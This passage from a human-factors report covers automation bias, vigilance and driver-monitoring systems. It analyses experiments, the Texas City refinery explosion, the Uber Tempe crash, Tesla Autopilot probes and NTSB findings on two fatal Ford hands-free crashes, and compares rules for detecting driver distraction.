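The competing work was essential. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

### Omission and commission

The only error participants in that experiment could make was failing to notice something, but an aid that gives instructions can also lead people to do something wrong. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, treats these as two forms of "automation bias". In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

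Eighty undergraduates worked through 100 events in another simulated flight, pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

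| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, against 3 per cent for those without it. They followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They still did better overall than students without the aid, with about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed.

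Each faulty event therefore did about four times as much harm as each ordinary event did good. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once about one event in five was faulty. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for button presses but not for a pilot who shuts down a working engine. It is also slightly biased against the aid, because any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, showed that the student had noticed it and so did not count as a miss.

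The students underestimated how many events the aid announced (about 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94) and underrated its instructions by a similar margin. Students who followed more of the wrong instructions tended to feel more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). So a person can believe that a machine is unreliable and still leave the job to it. The students had nothing at stake, though, and the group without the aid could not serve as a comparison for commission errors because it received no instructions.

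### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and attention that a person could spend on something else. Let p be the probability that the automation is wrong, L the loss that a check would avoid if it is, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose that comparing a reading with a second instrument takes £2 of a board operator's time, and that an undetected error would spoil £5,000 of product. A check saves £5 on average if the reading is wrong one time in 1,000, but only 50p if it is wrong one time in 10,000, so it is worth making only in the first case. An operator who stops checking after the instrument has become ten times more reliable is therefore making the right decision, even though it will eventually cost £5,000. If the error could start a £10 million fire, the same check would save £1,000 on average even at the lower error rate.

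The best interval between checks follows from similar reasoning. Suppose faults arise λ times an hour, and each costs d for every hour that it goes unnoticed. Checking every T hours costs c/T an hour. A fault lasts T/2 hours on average before the next check, so undetected faults cost λdT/2 an hour. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

T = √(2c / λd)

If a check costs £2, a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours on average, and an undetected fault loses £400 an hour, the best interval between checks is √10 hours, or about 3.2. If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval grows tenfold to about 32 hours. An operator who followed this rule exactly would then discover faults an average of 16 hours late, and an investigator might well call that negligent.

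The model assumes that the person knows p and L, but people learn least from experience about rare errors. It also assumes that the loss grows steadily. If the harm comes within seconds, as on a road, checking every few minutes is almost useless.

### The dispute over "complacency"

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), argued that researchers cannot call people complacent without working out how often they should have looked. Someone with several things to watch will miss some signals even with the best strategy. In the gauge experiment, each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of them, and one who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about five in six. The detection rates do not show which participant had the better strategy. Parasuraman and colleagues had also told participants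 to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated.

The definition of complacency they quote, from NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, has the same gap. It includes "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" but no standard for what would justify the assumption.

They also found that the variable group caught far more malfunctions without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management, which partly answers the objection. This suggests the constant group could have looked more often without doing much worse at the other tasks, though a small experiment could have missed some decline in them.

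*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimal monitoring strategy for a multi-task simulation. The strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applying the model to earlier data showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient.

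In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected to the concept of complacency, arguing that people apply the label after the fact. An investigator sees that an operator missed a warning, infers that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for missing the warning. Nothing could prove this explanation wrong, because the only evidence for it is the event it is supposed to explain.

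Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports concepts of this kind. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, questionnaires and bodily signs, separately from task success, and use them to predict performance. Parasuraman and colleagues defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust at length, but covered complacency mainly through its connection with trust. Their argument holds for laboratories that record where people look or what information they call up. Accident investigators rarely have such records, so Dekker and Hollnagel's warning still applies to their work.

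Level 2 cars avoid part of the problem because their design sets the standard for monitoring. The driver must watch the road the whole time, whether or not each glance is worthwhile. But this rule doesn't ensure that drivers will keep watching. A driver whose car has handled the last thousand miles will see little benefit in the next glance, so a designer who expects constant monitoring is relying on drivers to ignore their own experience.

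### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and filling a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) 2007 final report, the instrument measuring the tower's liquid level covered only about the bottom nine feet. The procedure called for a level in the middle of that range. Operators tended to fill the tower higher because they worried that a low level would damage the furnace heating the liquid, and the CSB found abnormally high levels in most start-ups over the previous five years.

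That morning, liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood about 158 feet above the base, but the control-room screen showed 7.9 feet and falling. The level instrument sensed the buoyancy of a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covered the cylinder, the reading depended on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell and so did the reading. Minutes later the tower overflowed, and hydrocarbon liquid erupted from a vent stack open to the air. One high-level alarm had been on since about 3 a.m. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, which was a failure of maintenance as much as of supervision.

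The board operator could have found the problem by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. At about 20,000 barrels a day, three hours of feed is 2,500 barrels, roughly two-thirds of the tower's 3,700-barrel volume. The tower could not have taken in that much with its outlet closed and still held less than nine feet of liquid. But the two flows appeared on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance between them. Outside, the sight glass, a window for reading the level directly, was too dirty to use.

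This check was clearly worth making under the cost model. BP's losses exceeded $1.5 billion, so even a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident would have justified spending $15,000 on a check. However, the operator was running three units and saw a plausible reading moving in a reassuring direction. The plant's design also made the check slower and harder than necessary.

"Over-reliance" describes only part of this accident. The operators were controlling the tower's level manually, although the procedure called for automatic control. They relied on a measurement that was outside its valid range, and the screen did not show this. A display showing the flows into and out of the tower side by side, with a running total of the difference, would probably have helped more than advice to be less trusting.

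### Tempe, 2018

In the Tempe crash of March 2018, a company and its employee each relied on the other to deal with an emergency, whereas people in Texas City had relied on an instrument. Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo at night with one safety driver aboard. According to the NTSB timeline summarised in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2019), the car detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, and about 1.3 seconds before impact its software determined that braking was needed. Uber's engineers had disabled that braking to give a smoother ride. The driver, who had received no useful warning from the car, saw the pedestrian about a second before impact and braked about a second after it.

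The NTSB found that the driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency.

Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies but had done little to make sure that she could. In late 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber therefore over-relied on its drivers in the same way that they over-relied on the car. It seldom checked them, so it seldom found the lapses that would have reduced its confidence. The driver and the company were not independent layers of protection, because each took less care on the assumption that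 the other would act.

Uber's cars were too unreliable for trust in them to explain the driver's inattention. According to Lawless, they struggled to average 13 miles between human interventions, or about 20 minutes at 40 mph, against about 5,600 miles for Waymo's. The driver therefore had good reason to keep watching, although most interventions do not prevent a crash and may not feel like narrow escapes. The gauge experiment, in which people supervised a poor but unchanging system as badly as a better one, may fit this case better than the idea that people stop watching a system because it has worked well. The phone alone may also be a sufficient explanation. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

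### Crashes with Autopilot in use

Much larger numbers come from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The agency opened it in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because it had too little information or because Autopilot had not been in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

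- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface gave poor grip, such as in the wet.

The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of over-reliance or inattention. In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA also counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Lee and See call this kind of mismatch poor calibration.

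The figures suggest that a driver who has formally agreed to supervise the car will not reliably do so. They cannot show how many of the drivers had trusted the car to brake and how many had stopped looking, and they give no crash rate.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

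NHTSA has also investigated the more capable system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which is still Level 2 in customers' cars. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Both inquiries concern what the software does as well as how well people supervise it. Even an attentive driver may have little time to stop a car that suddenly drives through a red light.

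### What reduces over-reliance

Telling people to check an automated aid does little to stop them following its wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of imperfect aid, with 48 working alone and the others in pairs. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, and those who also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only the explanation made a significant difference, and even then students followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor having a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

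Letting people experience an aid's failures seems to reduce over-reliance more than describing them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. The researchers measured how much of the information needed to check a diagnosis each participant called up, which gave them the standard of adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. People who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check less.

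Another approach is to hand control back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. Participants did a task manually for ten minutes, supervised the automation for ten, and then took over again. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and participants showed no lasting loss of skill when they resumed control. While supervising, however, they reported only 25 to 50 per cent of the automation's small deviations, depending on the task. The experiment also tested only a ten-minute gap in manual control, whereas a plant controller may run untouched for months.

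## Passive monitoring

People find it hard to keep watching a machine even when they know exactly what it can and cannot do. Psychologists began studying the problem during the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were, late in their shifts, missing echoes they would have caught at the start.

### Why watching is hard

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, imitated the radar task with a plain clock face and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved one step each second, but about 12 times in every half-hour it jumped two steps. Participants watched for two hours and had to press a key when they saw a double jump. On average they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. The decline largely disappeared when people alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when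 Mackworth told them after each double jump whether they had caught it.

Some researchers think attention drifts during monitoring because the task is dull. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching is tiring. People who have just finished a vigilance task rate its mental demands as high and report more stress than before. Blood flow in their brains slows as detection declines, but it does not slow in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect. A driver who picks up a phone after an hour of supervising may therefore be escaping from effort as much as from boredom. Rest should help if the driver is tired, whereas more activity should help if the driver is bored.

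The decline in vigilance found in the laboratory also seems to occur on real roads, although laboratory participants have nothing at stake and watch for meaningless signals. Biondi, Horrey and Donmez (2023), in *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, summarise an on-road study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Drivers' vigilance fell more with partial automation than in manual driving, and the size of the effect varied considerably between the cars.

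### Why people miss rare hazards

People also miss things because those things rarely appear. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. In the first, half the clips contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers needed slightly less than half a second. In the second, by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed 57 per cent of the hazards.

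A simple model shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose each scene gives the viewer an impression of danger that can be expressed as a number. Harmless scenes average 0 and hazardous ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer reacts to any scene above some cut-off. If a proportion p of the scenes are hazardous, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

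When half the scenes are hazardous, the best cut-off is 1 and the viewer catches 84 per cent of the hazards. When 1 per cent are hazardous, the best cut-off rises to about 3.3 and the viewer catches only about 10 per cent. The viewer sees equally well in both cases, and misses a larger share of the rare hazards only because it takes more evidence to believe that a rare event is happening.

In the model, a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing a stopped car is instead 99 times worse than braking for a shadow, the best cut-off returns to 1 even when only one scene in 100 contains a hazard. Stopped cars on a motorway are far rarer than that. Drivers presumably know that a collision is worse than needless braking, but they learn from long experience of empty lanes to expect nothing. Participants in vigilance experiments also learn how rare the signals are and become less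 willing to report one, which may explain part of the decline in detection.

### Losing the running picture

Someone can look at the right information and still not understand it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people navigation decisions to make on a simulated car journey. Some decided alone, and others had varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommended or chose the answer. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

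People who watched a fully automatic system took longer to decide after it failed. Their answers to questions during the task showed that they had noticed the basic facts as well as the other participants, but understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one. This supports Bainbridge's point that operators build a picture of the process by controlling it. It also suggests that a device that checks only where a person is looking could miss poor understanding.

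### San Antonio, February 2024

The first of the two fatal Ford crashes happened at 9.48 p.m. on a straight, lit stretch of motorway with little traffic. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane, for reasons the NTSB could not establish, and its driver had a very high blood alcohol level. The Ford's driver was sober. He had owned the car from new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car was steering itself in hands-free mode.

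The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had come upon it shortly before and changed lanes in time. The Ford's monitoring system had warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before. Each warning came only after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, so he must have been looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view and for about the next four seconds.

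The second warning came early enough. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking, a car at 75 mph needs about 130 metres to stop, and the Ford was still about 270 metres from the Honda. The driver apparently looked up, because the system did not go on to its stronger warnings. It recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
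| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. (Another passage in the NTSB's report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds for the three glances together, which conflicts with this itemised record.) Neither he nor the car braked or steered. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

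Glances this short are a poor way to recognise a stationary car at night. The main cue is looming, the growth of the car's image as it gets closer. An object of width w at distance D, approached at speed V, grows in the driver's view at a rate of about

wV / D²

Drivers typically start to notice that they are closing on a car when the angle it spans in their view grows by about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide and a speed of 33.4 metres per second, the rate reaches that value at about 140 metres, or 4.2 seconds before impact. Even a driver watching continuously would have had barely enough room to stop if he relied on this cue alone. However, some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, which would have given an attentive driver other cues, and he could also have changed lanes. The NTSB concluded that the driver in the crash had adequate opportunity to identify the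 Honda and at least begin to avoid it.

Looking away also slows drivers' reactions once they look back. In a simulator study of manual driving cited by the NTSB, Horrey and Wickens made hazards appear just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and collided more often.

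During these five seconds the Ford's monitoring system gave no warning and classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. A photograph it took two seconds before impact seems to show one eye closed and the other partly open, though the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The system was not designed to detect drowsiness. Ford's separate feature for that looks for changes in how the driver steers, so it works only when the driver is steering.

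### Two ways to time a distraction

The San Antonio driver got no warning in the last five seconds because of how the system measured time. It used a continuous timer, which works roughly like this:

1. Check the driver's gaze five times a second.
2. If the driver is looking away from the road, add 0.2 seconds to the timer.
3. If the driver is looking at the road, set the timer back to zero.
4. Warn when the timer reaches 5 seconds.

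Another kind of rule adds up separate glances. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the scheme that awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, defines a "short distraction" as a total of 10 seconds looking away from the road within any 30 seconds. In the simplest version, the system checks the gaze in the same way and warns when the total for the last 30 seconds reaches 10 seconds.

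Applied to the San Antonio record, the two rules give these values at the end of each glance:

| Glance | Continuous timer (warns at 5 s) | Accumulated time (warns at 10 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen, 1.4 s | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 |
| Screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road, 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 |
| Screen, 1.0 s | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 |

Neither rule issues a warning from these five seconds alone. If the driver kept repeating this pattern, the continuous timer would never get past 1.6 seconds, so it would never warn him. The accumulating rule would warn him after 12.4 seconds, which is still slow. At 75 mph, the car would have covered about 414 metres by then, slightly more than the distance over which the Honda was visible.

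The earlier warnings make the comparison more favourable to the accumulating rule. Suppose the driver looked away for exactly five seconds before each warning and watched the road whenever the record doesn't show where he was looking. His accumulated total would have reached 10 seconds at the second warning, 8 seconds before impact, so both rules would have produced a warning then. The total would have stayed at 10 or above until the crash, because each new glance at the screen made up for the older time dropping out of the 30-second window. The accumulating rule would therefore have continued to class him as distracted, while the continuous timer stopped doing so as soon as he looked up. He may have looked away for longer than this, in which case the accumulating rule would have warned him sooner.

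The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This seems too high because it includes the whole period before the first warning, most of which fell outside those 30 seconds. The documented total within them is 10 to 13 seconds.

Whether the driver gets a warning also depends on when the accumulated total resets to zero. According to the NTSB, Euro NCAP requires a two-second look at the road to reset it. Under the current protocol, which gives no number, a short distraction ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully. With a two-second reset, one look of that length between the two warnings would have restarted the count. Under the same assumptions as before, the total at impact would then have been no more than 9 seconds, too low for a warning.

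The reset also determines how little a driver can watch the road without triggering a warning. Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road for 4 per cent of the time. A strict limit of 10 seconds looking away in 30 requires the driver to watch the road for at least two-thirds of the time. The two-second reset lowers this to about one-fifth, because a driver can use almost the whole allowance in short glances away, look up for two seconds and start again.

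Euro NCAP also limits single long glances to 3 to 4 seconds, compared with Ford's 5. In San Antonio this would have triggered the second warning one or two seconds earlier. That might have helped more than the accumulating rule, because the driver would have been looking up while the Honda was still more than 300 metres away.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, another Ford of the same model hit two stationary cars at 3.16 a.m. One had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of the other had apparently stopped to help. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

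The Ford's driver was drunk and speeding, but the monitoring system recorded her gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash and classed her as attentive with high confidence. It had warned her once, 26 seconds before the crash. The stopped cars would have been in sight for about five seconds, or less if a car that swerved round them had been blocking her view. At the 45 mph speed limit, she would have had nearly eight seconds to see them.

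A photograph from two seconds before impact shows the driver with her eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel, and a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators did not have the phone and could not check for other uses.

Investigators tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. They seated another driver in a parked car of the same model and had him hold a phone in the same position. When he looked at the phone, whether it was upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the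 driver, so the system can estimate where the driver is looking but cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test involved only one driver and a stationary car. It shows that she could have used her phone without triggering a warning, but does not prove that she did.

European tests may not catch this either. Euro NCAP checks whether a system detects a phone in the driver's lap, on the dashboard or in several positions around the wheel. It also tests a phone held up against the view through the windscreen, but excludes the central part of the driver's view. The phone in Philadelphia was probably close to that excluded area. A higher camera might capture the phone, and a system could also detect a raised hand or eyes that move as if reading.

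### How drivers behave over weeks and months

The two Ford drivers were not unusual in looking away. The NTSB cites several studies that recorded people driving their own or borrowed cars and found that, with partial automation, drivers handle phones and screens more and look away from the road for longer at a time. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after four weeks with a Volvo that kept itself in lane as they were at the start. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more non-driving activity with newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, than with older ones from the same manufacturer.

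A better system can therefore make passive monitoring worse. It gives the driver less to do and fewer reminders that it can fail, which increases both boredom and trust. However, these studies measure behaviour, not crashes, so their averages may overstate the risk for a driver who looks at a phone on an empty motorway but puts it away in heavy traffic.

Reminders change what drivers do, but not always as intended. Some cars check only whether the driver is turning the steering wheel slightly. In the 2016 Williston crash, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), also cited by the NTSB, drivers using a system of this kind received a first hands-on-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers who are warned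 this often can learn to touch the wheel at each warning and then carry on with something else.

Reminders that keep a driver's eyes on the road may not prevent over-reliance. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car failed to respond to an object in its path, and 21 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. Measuring their gaze would not have detected this over-reliance.

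Biondi and colleagues report that the American Automobile Association tested two systems that detect distraction with cameras and two that use steering sensors. The camera systems were more accurate, though neither was perfect. Biondi and colleagues also summarise a study of everyday driving in which drivers glanced mainly by moving their eyes far more often than by turning their heads, so a camera that tracks only head position will miss many glances. Four experimental algorithms combined glances with speed, steering and other data. They identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when there was no distraction, and the accuracy of one fell to 30 per cent when distraction was high.

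### Ratings and rules

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates how well 14 systems prevent misuse and keep drivers involved. To get the top rating, a system has to monitor both gaze and hands, warn with sound as well as a display, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The results, under a test procedure published in March 2024, were mostly bad:

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
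| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Only two systems were rated acceptable for driver monitoring, and both were in the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. One of them, Ford's hands-free system, was also rated good for attention reminders. Its overall rating was poor, but its only poor category score was for whether drivers can use the automation with emergency braking switched off. The system had the best monitoring score in the group, yet it classed both drivers in the crashes as attentive, so a high score does not mean that a system will detect every common form of inattention.

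When it published the ratings, IIHS said that at least one system had performed well in each category and that some fixes might need only a software update. This is hard to reconcile with the monitoring ratings, none of which was good. Some of the results are also out of date. For example, IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall. IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings between May and October 2026.

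The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, for manual driving as well as partial automation. The United States has no equivalent requirement. After the Ford investigation, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give more than one kind of warning soon enough to limit the time spent looking away. It made similar recommendations to Ford for its new cars. The NTSB cannot require these changes, and NHTSA has been researching monitoring for years without setting a standard.

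Besides warning a distracted driver, a car can respond earlier to hazards. The earlier version of the European protocol, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), rewards cars that make their collision warnings or emergency braking more sensitive when the driver looks away. The change must take effect within one second of the driver looking away continuously, and must bring the response forward by at least 0.2 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels less than 7 metres in 0.2 seconds, but the gain does not depend on the driver reacting to an additional alert. It would probably not have helped in San Antonio, where the Ford's emergency braking never identified the Honda as a hazard.

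### The carmakers' case

Carmakers have a reasonable argument against very strict monitoring, because drivers have to look away from the road ahead to check mirrors, read the speedometer and look over their shoulders. The best monitor would allow more time for a mirror than for a phone, but Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) points out that the two can be close together in the camera's view. A system that cannot tell them apart has to apply the three-second limit to both, so it will give more warnings to people who are driving properly. Seeing Machines sells monitoring technology and benefits when carmakers buy more accurate systems, but the problem is real. Drivers who get too many false warnings may ignore them or stop using the automation.

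Each of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car electronics. A system that warned about every glance that short would warn constantly in ordinary driving. This is a good argument against shortening the continuous timer, but a weak one against adding up glances, because the danger came from the pattern of glances.

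Responding to the investigation, Ford emphasised that the NTSB had found no faulty equipment. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, it said that its hands-free system had no quality defects and that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". Alcohol was clearly a factor in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, the driver with alcohol in his blood was in the stopped Honda. The alcohol may explain why the Honda was there, but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it. According to Shepardson's Reuters report, Ford noted more precisely that its own customer was impaired in one of the two crashes. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously.

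In San Antonio the timer worked as Ford had designed it, but a rule can be unsafe even when no part is broken. CBT News, a motor-trade publication, reports that the board thought the crashes would still have happened with a newer version of the system, which makes it harder to blame the owners for using old software. NHTSA had three open investigations of the Ford system at the time.

The NTSB considered Ford's camera an improvement on systems that rely on steering alone, and approved of limiting the hands-free mode to roads that Ford has mapped. It would also like designers to give drivers something to do. Some cars let the driver steer gently within the lane without switching the automation off. Research cited by the NTSB found that this makes the car keep to the centre of the lane less precisely but keeps drivers more engaged. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the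 wheel, and drivers who pay for a hands-free car may not want to steer.

### Watching a plant

Board operators have to stay alert for much longer than most drivers, often through a 12-hour shift, but they do not have to watch constantly. Alarms alert them when a variable crosses a limit, and between alarms they check the screens for anything unusual. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each of 20 screens would take five minutes to check them all. In that time, the level in the example tank would rise by 2.5 percentage points, while a car at 75 mph would travel 10 kilometres. An operator can therefore look away for minutes at a time and still monitor a slow process well, so the rules for judging a driver's attention would make little sense in a control room.

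Researchers have mostly described how operators monitor plants and have seldom timed their monitoring. For *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) observed control rooms at nuclear power stations. They found that the main difficulty was picking out meaningful changes from a large number of readings and alarms, rather than staying awake and attentive. Many of those readings and alarms reflected maintenance or equipment already known to be faulty. The French accident figures fit this finding, since most of the operators who failed to perceive a problem did not have the information they needed.

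The operators at these power stations also invented ways to make monitoring easier. They put a graph of an important variable on a spare screen, changed an alarm's limit so that the alarm would alert them to a small change, or left a note or marker as a reminder of something unusual. These habits give operators small tasks to do while they wait, each with an expected result. An operator who has predicted that a level will stop rising in ten minutes has a reason to check it then, and will learn something if the prediction is wrong. This resembles the active processing that Endsley and Kiris found missing in people who only watched.

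People also look more often at things that change quickly. The psychologist John Senders found this in laboratory work in the 1960s, with practised observers watching dials. The habit is efficient, but it can leave a stuck sensor unexamined for hours because its reading never moves. A display comparing flows, which Texas City lacked, can reveal such a fault.

Long hours can make these habits hard to maintain. The CSB found that some operators at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and thought fatigue had probably affected their decisions. Regular breaks and limits on consecutive shifts are the most direct remedy, and they fit Mackworth's finding that people who rested every other half-hour kept up their performance. A second operator can make breaks possible if the two agree who is watching. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiments, which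 suggests that adding another person is not enough on its own.

Plants can also keep operators involved by leaving them some work that matters, such as planning a change of production rate or finding out why a controller has been opening a valve further than usual. Paperwork is a poor substitute, as Bainbridge pointed out about written logs. Operators have to stop this work when something urgent happens, or it becomes a distraction. A board operator with half an hour to respond can safely investigate a puzzling trend on another screen, but a driver at Level 2 can do very little except drive.

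## Mode confusion

A person can watch a machine closely and still act wrongly, because the same action can have different effects in different modes. A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it does with its inputs. Most plant controllers have an automatic mode, in which the controller moves the valve, and a manual mode, in which the board operator does. Suppose the display for the example tank has a single box for entering a number. Typing 60 in automatic mode sets the target level to 60 per cent, but in manual mode it opens the inlet valve to 60 per cent and leaves it there while the tank fills. An operator who types 60 in manual mode, thinking the controller is in automatic, makes a mode error. Mode confusion is the mistaken belief that led to the error, and the operator may have held it for hours before acting on it.

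*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, probably because of mode confusion. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a mode in which "3.3" meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so the crew could not see the ground. The crash killed 87 people.

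### Two state machines

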